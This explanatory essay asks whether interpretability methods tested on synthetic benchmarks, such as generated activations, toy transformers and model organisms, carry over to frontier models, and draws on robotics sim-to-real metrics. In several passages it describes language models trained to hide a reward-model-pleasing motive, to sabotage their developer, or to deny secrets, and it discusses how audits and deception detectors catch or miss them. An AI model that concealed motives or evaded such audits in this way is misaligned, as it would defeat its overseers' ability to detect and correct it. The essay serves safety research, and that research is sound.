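# Do interpretability results on synthetic benchmarks carry over to frontier models?

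## Background: interpretability methods, synthetic benchmarks and the reality gap

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Its methods are hard to check on widely used language models because nobody knows in advance how these models work inside. Researchers therefore test many methods on synthetic benchmarks, which they build so that they know the right answer. It is still an open question whether methods that score well on these benchmarks also work well on real models.

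Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such test. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. A language model acting as an auditor then had to work out the motivation behind these habits. One of its tools was a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal numbers into readable English. The auditor found the motivation in 12% to 15% of its attempts with this tool and in under 3% without it.

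Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously, but it had already used the same tool in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both were frontier models, among the most capable general models of their time. Readers could easily conclude that the tool would expose a hidden motive in a frontier model if one existed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) explicitly make a similar inference about a different kind of audit, which relies on observed behaviour. They caught three Claude variants that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, and they treat this as evidence that the audit would catch current Claude models doing the same without concealment.

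How safely the result carries over depends on details of the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the hidden motive as a wish to please the reward model, a second network that scores a model's answers during training. The Haiku variant learned about reward models from made-up documents on a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 of their biases. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. A motive that arose by accident in ordinary training might have no such single source, and might leave a fainter or quite different trace. The researchers also read the model's activations at a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature. When they trained the tool on a later layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, its output no longer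 mentioned reward models. An auditor of a new frontier model may have no such earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

### Activations, features and superposition

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total, called the residual stream, as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

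Some early work tried to match each neuron to a single concept. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the property is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal role, so that strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour.

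A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. In the smallest example, a network stores two features in one dimension, f₁ as a positive number and f₂ as a negative one, so that the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. If the two are rarely present together, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both by treating positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂, and it errs only when both are present. A linear decoder cannot separate them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, as the two features become rarer, the nonlinear decoder's unexplained variance shrinks towards zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half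 of each feature's variance unexplained.

Superposition causes interference, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated both in small artificial networks, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Methods for reading and changing activations

Because of superposition, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its number and adds the results to give a reconstruction, â. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖², while a penalty or a fixed cap keeps the list sparse. Each entry in the list, called a latent, is a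 candidate feature, which analysts interpret by reading the texts that activate it most. The objective doesn't require the dictionary directions to match the ones the model uses, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, an SAE can score well while splitting one of the model's features into several latents.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to detect one property from a model's activations. The researcher must choose the property beforehand and train the probe on activations from labelled examples with and without it, such as true and false statements. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a study of models trained on chess games in which probes on an untrained network, with random weights, still scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights. Castling rights correlate with the move number,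 which is easy to read from the activations.

Circuit finding looks for the mechanism behind a behaviour. The methods treat the model as a graph of parts and connections, and search for a circuit, which is a small subgraph that carries out a given task. The evidence usually comes from an intervention in which the researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output with its value on another prompt, and measures how much the answer changes. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. A single token is a narrow target compared with the long transcripts that frontier models produce.

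The logit lens needs no training. A language model uses its unembedding matrix at the last layer to turn the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an intermediate layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens, as if the model had to answer early. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used it in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* on models they had trained to know a secret and deny knowing it. In one hand-picked example, a model that had learned to treat its user as female replied that it had no information about the user's gender, while its activations pointed clearly to "female".

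Activation steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. A common method takes pairs of contrasting prompts, such as ones with honest and dishonest responses, subtracts one set's activations from the other's, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model writes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) used this method to push models towards revealing hidden behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) instead derives its vector from the difference in activations between a model with a planted behaviour and the model it was made from. This comparison isn't available for a frontier model with an accidental flaw, because there is no other model that differs from it only in that flaw.

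An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added the activations to the oracle's residual stream at placeholder positions in a prompt, next to a question such as whether a text is positive in tone. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In their introductory example, a model playing the word game Taboo gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle names the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

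Oracles are hard to evaluate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the ones they trained could confidently invent answers, and that simply rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten points in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could. Such an answer reveals nothing more about the model's internal state. The natural language autoencoder is closely related, but it writes a free description instead of answering a question. It is trained to produce descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the original activation.

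### Missing ground truth and three ways to supply it

Researchers already use these tools on large models. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, a form of circuit analysis. This work lacks ground truth, the known right answer against which researchers score a method's output. Nobody has a list of the features inside Claude, so researchers can't count how many of them an SAE has found.

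Researchers can partly check an interpretability method without ground truth. Readings from the natural language autoencoder suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the model's actual belief, so they rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The readings fell or stayed level every time, although several of the differences were within noise. This supports the direction of the readings but does not calibrate their size, so a reading of 20% need not mean a 20% belief.

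Another substitute is a proxy score, such as how well a written description of an SAE latent predicts when the latent is active. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values scored 0.87 on this measure, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. Because the measure barely separates learned directions from random ones, it is a poor substitute for knowing the right answer. This weakness supports the call in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) for a wider suite of networks with known explanations.

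A synthetic benchmark is a test whose builders know the right answer because they put it there. Three kinds are in use, and they differ in how closely they resemble a real model.

Generated activations are the most remote, since they involve no language model at all. The experimenter fixes a set of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, decides at random for each sample which features are present and how strongly, and adds them up:

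a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

The strengths c are mostly zero, and b is a constant offset. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Some of its features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when another does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Researchers can then score an SAE on each direction and each sample. The benchmark assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, which is in doubt for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and present the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE design that fails even when its own assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is sound as long as the artificial data are not harder than real activations in some other respect. However, success on the benchmark does not imply success on a real model.

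Small networks with planted circuits come closer, because they are working transformers. The compiler Tracr turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The experimenter knows what each component does, and can therefore check whether a circuit-finding method returns exactly the components in the circuit. But compiled networks are not trained, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from them may not generalise to naturally trained networks.

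Model organisms are the synthetic benchmarks closest to frontier models. They are language models trained to have a chosen behaviour so that researchers can test tools for finding it. The Haiku variant that favours chocolate is one example. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms from a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained some on chats that display the behaviour and others on documents that describe it, then trained all of them not to confess. Model organisms provide less detailed ground truth, because the experimenter knows what the model does but not which features or circuits make it do so. Researchers usually score a tool by whether it helps an auditor name the behaviour.

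Tests on model organisms also assume that the organisms are representative enough of deployed models for the findings to generalise, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism*. Cywiński and colleagues feared that training on a few hundred examples about one secret would leave an artificial mark in the activations and make the tools look unrealistically effective, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Szablewski and colleagues have since found that the training method strongly affects how easily tools uncover the same behaviour.

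### The reality gap and the performance gap

Robotics has a long-standing version of this problem. Training a robot in the physical world is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often train its controller, or policy, in a simulator and then move it to the real machine. Every simulator simplifies the real world, for example by treating flexible limbs as rigid, ignoring the drop in battery voltage under load, or reducing the contact between a gripper and an object to a few points. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors, with no guarantee that it will work on the robot. Similarly, an auditing tool that succeeds by detecting the marks of artificial training is not guaranteed to work on models without those marks.

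Their survey distinguishes two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. It lies mainly in dynamics, where the same action in the same state leads to different outcomes, and in perception, where the same state produces different sensor readings. The performance gap concerns a particular policy, and is the difference between its score in simulation and its score in reality:

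G(Mₛ, Mᵣ, π) = |Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π)|

Here Mₛ and Mᵣ are the simulated and the real environment, and π is the policy. Jₛ(π) and Jᵣ(π) are its expected returns in each, meaning the average total reward per run, with later rewards counting for less. The performance gap is the absolute difference between these two returns. If a walking controller has an expected return of 90 in simulation and 60 on the robot, the gap is 30. The gap would also be 30 if the controller did 30 points better on the robot, and it would be zero if the controller's expected return were zero in both. A small gap means that the simulation is a good predictor of the policy's real return, even if that return is low.

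Aljalbout and colleagues stress that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable in practice nor necessary. A policy can transfer despite the reality gap if it is robust to the differences between simulation and reality. For example, a controller that hardly depends on friction loses little performance when the simulator models friction inaccurately. Engineers can encourage such robustness through domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings widely during training. By the same logic, a convincing simulator can still mislead if its one error concerns something the policy relies on.

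In interpretability, the synthetic benchmark corresponds to the simulator, the real language model to the real environment, and the method under test to the policy. The reality gap then consists of all the differences between, for example, generated activations and Claude's, and the performance gap is the difference between a method's score on the benchmark and its score on Claude. A critic who shows that a benchmark is artificial has identified a reality gap but must still show that it affects the method being tested. The performance gap covers only one method at a time, so correlation measures are needed to assess whether the better of two methods on the benchmark is also better on the real model.

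The comparison with robotics is weakest at the term Jᵣ. Roboticists can estimate it by running the robot and counting how often it falls. The corresponding score for a frontier model requires ground truth that researchers don't have, which is why they built synthetic benchmarks.

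## Deciding what is supposed to carry over

The lack of a real score matters more for some claims about transfer than for others. Someone who says a result transfers may mean that a method will get the same score on the real model, or only that the better of two methods on the benchmark will also be the better one there. They may also mean that a method will fail in the same way, or that a phenomenon seen in an artificial network also occurs in the real one. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a benchmark can support one while misleading people about another.

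### Scores, rankings, failures and phenomena

The claim that scores carry over needs the strongest evidence. If it holds, a probe that catches 90% of a model organism's lies should also catch about 90% of a frontier model's, which matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on the probe. To support the claim, researchers must show that the gap between the two scores is small, using the same measure for both and enough trials to tell a small gap from noise. In robotics, *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) compared six robot policies on four tasks, with 50 attempts per task on a real arm and 50 in a simulator whose scenes imitate the real ones. MiniVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, opened a drawer in 32 real attempts and 30 simulated ones.

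A team that only has to choose between two SAE designs needs only a claim about ranking. All the benchmark scores may be 20 points too high, as long as the order holds. Testing whether it holds requires scores for several methods on both the benchmark and the frontier model. A measure such as the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) can then summarise how closely the two sets of scores correlate. A single pair of methods is weak evidence, because a worthless benchmark would still order the pair correctly about half the time. In the drawer-closing task, the simulator reversed the order of one pair by a wide margin. A policy called SuSIE closed the drawer 41 times out of 50 in simulation, and another, OpenVLA, closed it only twice. On the real arm, SuSIE closed it 13 times and OpenVLA 46.

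To show that a failure carries over, researchers need to find the same kind of error in synthetic data and in real models, and preferably the same cause. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) looked for SAEs that score well without finding the right features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each sample and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The same team also compared partly random SAEs with trained ones, as mentioned earlier, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The partly random SAEs scored close to the trained ones on picking out labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).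 Both experiments suggest that an SAE can score well with the wrong features, but only the synthetic one measures how many features are wrong, so the evidence from Gemma is indirect.

A claim about a phenomenon needs a recognisable pattern in both systems and an experiment in the small one that changes the supposed cause. Superposition shows how such a claim can hold only in part. In early toy models, where features were mostly independent, networks spread feature directions apart in regular geometric shapes. In real language models, researchers found clusters of related features and a circle formed by the months of the year. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trace the difference to the data. They trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia, so that the features were known but occurred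 together as they do in real text. Clusters and the circle of months both appeared. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so interference from the overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct both.

The clusters faded when the researchers gave the network more dimensions and returned when they penalised large weights, which developers commonly do when training language models. This makes the explanation plausible for language models too, although something else could produce the same shapes there.

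### The one-sided argument

Many researchers accept that success on a synthetic benchmark proves little but still draw firm conclusions from failure. Their argument has two premises:

1. The synthetic case is at least as easy as the real one in every respect that matters to the method.
2. A method that fails on an easier case will also fail on a harder one.

It follows that a method that fails on the benchmark will fail on real models. Success on the benchmark doesn't show that a method will work on a real model, which may add a difficulty that the benchmark lacks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this argument when they call SynthSAEBench a lower bound, and Korznikov and colleagues use it when they stress that three SAE designs fail "even in the simplest toy setting".

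The first premise is empirical, and the robot results show how it can be false. Open-π0, another of the six policies, put a toy eggplant into a sink in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones. Anyone who had applied the one-sided argument would have discarded the only policy that could do the task, since the other five failed every real attempt. For the reverse task in the same scene, moving the eggplant from the sink to a basket, the simulation overestimated Open-π0's success, with 45 successes in simulation and 7 in reality. It underestimated MiniVLA's, with 10 in simulation and 38 in reality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect different policies differently. If so, a simulator can be called easier or harder than reality only for a given policy and task.

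Something similar happens with SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simpler version of their test, in which every feature was equally likely to be present. An SAE design called BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features in this version, fewer than in the more realistic version with common and rare features. It probably did better in the realistic version because common features are easier to learn. Nearly all the features it recovered there were among the most frequent. The TopK design did worse in the realistic version, recovering 43% of the features compared with 99.9% in the simple one. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for every sample, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

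Synthetic activations can also be more crowded than real ones. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, ignoring sign (0 means a right angle and 1 the same line). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even with ten trillion random directions, the average closest-neighbour similarity would be below 0.1 in 6,000 or more dimensions, a realistic width for a large model. On this measure, the "simplest toy setting" is harder than a frontier model. But the calculation assumes that a real model's directions are random, and the clusters Prieto and colleagues discuss suggest that related features lie much closer together. TopK's near-perfect score shows that crowding alone does not make the task impossible.

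Model organisms raise the same doubt. Researchers often train them to deny their planted behaviour, so they may be harder to audit than a model with an accidental flaw that it never learned to hide.

A failure on a synthetic benchmark can still be a reason to reject a method, if real models share the property that causes the failure. A researcher should identify that property by changing one property of the benchmark at a time, and then show that real models have it too. For example, if the failure disappears when the directions are less crowded, it counts against the method only to the extent that features in real models are equally crowded.

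How little success shows depends on how many bad methods also succeed. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | works on real models) / P(pass | does not work on real models)

Suppose every good method passes a test. If 90% of bad methods also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is good by only about 1.1, but if 10% do, it multiplies them by 10. Passing an easy test is therefore almost no evidence that a method works. At a workshop held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, researchers discussed testing deception detectors on simple transcripts of models that had been told to deceive. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, they concluded that such tests were too easy or too unrealistic to be informative. Estimating the pass rate of bad methods properly requires knowing which methods are bad on real models, so results from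 real models are still needed.

### Four places where a benchmark can differ from a model

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides the reality gap into four components, each with its own symptoms and remedies. The table applies these components to interpretability, to help a researcher who suspects that a benchmark is misleading know where to look. The mapping is an analogy, since most interpretability methods do not act in an environment as a robot does. However, *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) also goes beyond robotics, applying a similar division (observation, action, transition and reward) to AI agents built on large general models.

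| Gap | In robotics | Counterpart in interpretability | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The simulator gets the consequences of an action wrong, for example because its friction is off | The synthetic network computes its answers differently from the real model | Make the same intervention in both and compare the effects |
| Observation | Simulated sensors report something different from real ones | The activations differ in scale or noise, or carry traces of artificial training | Compare activation statistics on matched prompts |
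| Distribution | Training omits objects, starting positions or tasks that the robot will meet | The benchmark omits features, prompts or behaviours that occur in the real model | Report scores separately for each kind of feature or behaviour |
| Objective | The simulator counts an outcome as a success that would be a failure in reality | The score rewards something other than a correct explanation | Compare high-scoring outputs with the known answer |

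The objective gap is easy to overlook because it can exist even when the synthetic data is accurate. In robotics, a simulator may count a plug as inserted because it reaches the right depth in its socket, even if it would not stay there. Explained variance has the same weakness as a score for SAEs, and making the activations more realistic would not fix it. In Korznikov and colleagues' simpler test, BatchTopK explained about two-thirds of the variance while missing nearly every feature.

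The mapping also leaves out feedback. A robot's early mistake can put it in a position that its training never covered, where it makes further mistakes. *Physical AI* gives a standard result for policies that copy an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε per step, its extra loss over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. A probe that reads activations once avoids this problem because its errors don't affect what the model does next. But errors can compound when an auditor chooses each question based on earlier readings, or when a researcher steers the model while it writes. A tool with small errors on single prompts could therefore do much worse in a long audit.

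### When nobody can see the failure

*Physical AI* illustrates the search for a gap between simulation and reality with robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots stall while pulling. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the approach looks the same but the drawer opens easily, so they suspect the simulated drawer. They measure the real one and find a soft-close damper that the simulation lacked.

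This investigation starts because somebody notices a closed drawer, but a wrong reading of a real model often has no such visible consequence. If a probe classifies a dishonest response from a frontier model as honest, the transcript may look ordinary. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith and Chughtai, 2025) argues that researchers cannot properly test detectors of strategic deception because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

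It is hard to establish what a model believes. When Anthropic researchers built a dataset of lies, they could easily check whether a statement was false, but a lie also requires the model to know that it is false. They first asked each question neutrally to find out the model's belief, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. A second language model, given the full facts, then reviewed the candidates, and about 25% of the labels changed. A detector scored against the original labels could have had many correct answers marked wrong.

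Without reliable labels, it is harder to test whether method rankings carry over, not just scores, because ranking methods on the real model also requires a trustworthy score for each one.

### The dispute over toy systems

Researchers who work on small networks often hear that their results may not apply to large language models. One defence is that other sciences also start with simple cases. Gregor Mendel found the rules of inheritance in pea plants, which he could cross and whose traits he could count, and medical researchers test drugs on mice, although many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Small networks allow similar control. *Which Circuit is it?* points out that researchers can sometimes list every possible subcircuit of a toy model, which is infeasible for a frontier model. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that even methods that cannot scale to frontier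 models may reveal motifs that recur in larger networks and help researchers design more efficient methods.

The comparison with mice only partly justifies relying on synthetic benchmarks. A drug that works in mice still has to pass trials in people, which show whether patients recover. Many interpretations of a frontier model can't be tested in a comparable way. Mice also share much of their biology with humans, while generated activations don't come from a network at all. The comparison is much more convincing for phenomena and mechanisms, which researchers can look for again in larger models, than for benchmark scores.

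Critics object that real models use the same components in many circuits, whereas a toy network trained on one task may have enough spare capacity to avoid any overlap. A component that seems to do arithmetic on arithmetic prompts may mostly do something else on ordinary text, and a toy trained only on arithmetic can't show this. The toy may also learn a different solution from the real model's. Given "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early language model, does this with several kinds of attention head (the parts that move information between tokens) working in sequence. A transformer with one layer and two heads can solve a symbolic version of the task perfectly, so even a complete explanation of the small network would describe a different mechanism from GPT-2 small's.

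One reply is to build the overlap into the toy model. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that arise from interference between features. They regard these connections as a central obstacle to getting from explanations of single examples to an explanation of the whole model. The Wikipedia autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues restores the correlations that earlier toy models lacked. This approach answers the objection only for complications that researchers already know about. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso name the others, the "unknown unknowns", as the most important limitation of their own synthetic data.

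## Measuring how well a simulation predicts reality

Roboticists run the same policies in simulation and on the robot, then compare the scores. They can thereby detect the effects of differences between the simulator and reality that nobody has thought of, because any simulator flaw that affects the policies' performance also affects the comparison.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues used this approach to ask whether a method that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot. They called this property predictivity and argued that it is a better standard for a simulator than realistic images or accurate physics.

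### Nine navigation models in a scanned room

A model had to drive a small wheeled robot to a goal specified only by its distance and direction. At each step it could move the robot forward 25 cm, turn it 30 degrees or stop it. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 200 steps.

The team set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three arrangements of increasing difficulty. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then tested nine models, one for each combination of three kinds of input (depth readings, camera images, and depth estimated from camera images) and three training set-ups. All nine had been trained in simulation on other buildings. Each model drove five routes through each arrangement three times, both on a real robot and in the simulator, for a total of 405 runs in each.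 The real runs took 40.5 hours altogether, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

Kadian and colleagues scored the models on success rate and on success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed run scores zero on SPL, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. They began with simulator settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation.

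With these settings, all but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, although their real success rates varied widely. Simulated scores so close to 1 could not separate good models from mediocre ones, and the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) for success was only 0.18. For SPL it was 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models still ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality. A real-world version of the competition might have had a different winner.

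Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping, and the models had learned to use this to get around obstacles. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, so a slide around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall. The real robot had a bump sensor that stopped it when it hit something.

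The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised SRCC to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success and reduced the number of reversed pairs from nine to five.

It is surprising that zero error worked best, because real robots never move exactly as instructed. The team suggests that its error model, taken from other researchers' measurements of the same type of robot, may not reflect real conditions. Random error also makes the simulated scores less precise, which can lower a correlation by itself. Either way, adding error to make the simulator more realistic made it less predictive. Realism did matter for the scanned surfaces, where deleting 5% of the triangles lowered SRCC by 23%.

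Kadian and colleagues chose the best settings using the same nine models on which they report the improvement, so the new figures may be somewhat optimistic. The risk is limited because the challenge settings already had zero random error and the only change was to turn off sliding, which had a clear physical justification. The risk would be much greater for someone who adjusted a dozen properties of a synthetic benchmark until it agreed with a few real results, and they should check the final version on methods not used in the tuning.

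### Calculating SRCC and MMRV

SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores, with one point for each method. If Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real scores of method i, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages, then

SRCC = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

An SRCC near 1 means that real scores rise almost linearly with simulated ones, and an SRCC near 0 means that simulated scores are a poor guide to real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a low SRCC is a problem even if policies do well in reality, because developers still have to check most changes on the robot.

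The published SPL scores are enough to reproduce the calculation. The table lists the models from best to worst on the real robot.

| Input | Random error in training | Sliding in training | Real SPL | Simulated SPL, sliding on | Simulated SPL, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.0 | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | 1.0 | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth | 0 | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
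| Camera images | 0 | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth | 0.5 | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | 0 | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Estimated depth | 0.5 | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Camera images | 1.0 | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Camera images | 0.5 | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With sliding on, the numerator is 0.0892 and the two sums of squares are 0.1808 and 0.1201, so SRCC is 0.0892 / √(0.1808 × 0.1201) = 0.61. With sliding off, SRCC is 0.1135 / √(0.1411 × 0.1201) = 0.87. The small differences from the published 0.603 and 0.875 come from rounding in the table.

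*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu et al., 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this measure. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship between simulated and real performance isn't a straight line. It also ignores how far apart the policies are, so if they all perform about equally well in reality, small chance differences can change the coefficient drastically. An ordinary rank correlation solves only the first problem, because it treats a swap between two nearly equal policies the same as a swap between a good one and a bad one.

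They therefore proposed the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies, the rank violation is

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if (Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ), and 0 otherwise

In words, a pair in the right order costs nothing, and a pair in the wrong order costs the difference between the two real scores. MMRV takes the largest violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

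With sliding on, the simulator's largest ranking error involves two models with a training error of 0.5. The model with estimated depth had a real SPL of 0.53 and the model with camera images had 0.33, but the simulator ranked them the other way round, at 0.37 and 0.50. The violation for this pair is 0.20, the difference between their real SPLs. In table order, the largest violations for each model are 0, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.15, 0.08, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20, which average 0.11. With sliding off, they are 0, 0.05, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0, 0.09, 0.09 and 0, which average 0.04. The 0.07 comes from two models that tie at 0.58 after rounding. Without that tie, the average would be 0.03.

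MMRV is easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the real score. With sliding on, the typical model's worst misranking was about 11 points of SPL. But a low MMRV can also mean that the methods have similar real scores, so it is best to report it with the range of those scores.

### How much a few methods can show

Nine methods are few for estimating a correlation. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in a correlation r is Fisher's transformation, z = artanh(r). For n methods, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.41 for nine. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to r gives a 95% confidence interval for the SPL correlation of −0.10 to 0.90 with sliding on, and 0.50 to 0.97 with sliding off.

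The simulator may therefore have had no predictive value for SPL under the challenge settings. With sliding off, it very probably had some, but the interval is too wide to show how far to trust it. If the true correlation were 0.97, a team could reasonably choose between models in simulation alone, but at 0.50, simulated scores would account for only a quarter of the variation in real ones.

These intervals also don't show whether turning off sliding helped, because both correlations use the same real scores. Williams's test, which allows for this, gives a p-value of about 0.14 on the rounded scores in the table. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the best reason to think the improvement is real is that the researchers found out how sliding had misled them.

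More runs per model would do little to narrow the intervals, since n is the number of models. The team would have needed about 62 models to raise the lower limit for a correlation of 0.875 from 0.50 to 0.80. This estimate treats the models as independent, but these nine shared one architecture. Interpretability researchers may have even fewer methods to compare. With four SAE designs, as in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, a correlation of 0.9 would have an interval from −0.45 to almost 1.

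More runs do help with a different problem, called attenuation. Random noise in the scores makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of simulated scores × reliability of real scores)

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences between methods. Suppose the true success rates of a group of policies are around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, both in simulation and in reality, so the true variance is 0.01. Twenty real trials per policy add a sampling variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125, so the reliability of the real scores is 0.01/0.0225, or 0.44. With 1,000 simulated trials per policy, the reliability of the simulated scores is 0.98. A true correlation of 0.90 between simulated and real success rates would then appear as 0.90 × √(0.44 × 0.98), or about 0.59. With 200 real trials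 per policy, it would appear as 0.84.

A low correlation can therefore mean that the simulator is poor or that the real test was too short. The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. If the same language model scores both the synthetic and the real results and is biased towards the same methods in both, the correlation can be too high.

### Why recent results differ so much

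Robot policies have become much more general since 2020, and many can now attempt tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Testing them properly takes a large number of real trials, which makes simulation more attractive. However, studies published in 2026 disagree about how well simulation predicts real performance.

Some of the best results come from comparisons with RoboArena, a project that tests policies on real robots at many sites. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) tested policies in simulated homes and compared their success at picking up objects with results from 752 RoboArena picking tasks. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation was 0.98. The simulated homes were not copies of the RoboArena sites, so a simulator can be predictive without replicating a particular place. For opening and closing things such as drawers, there were fewer real trials, and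 the correlations were positive but less certain.

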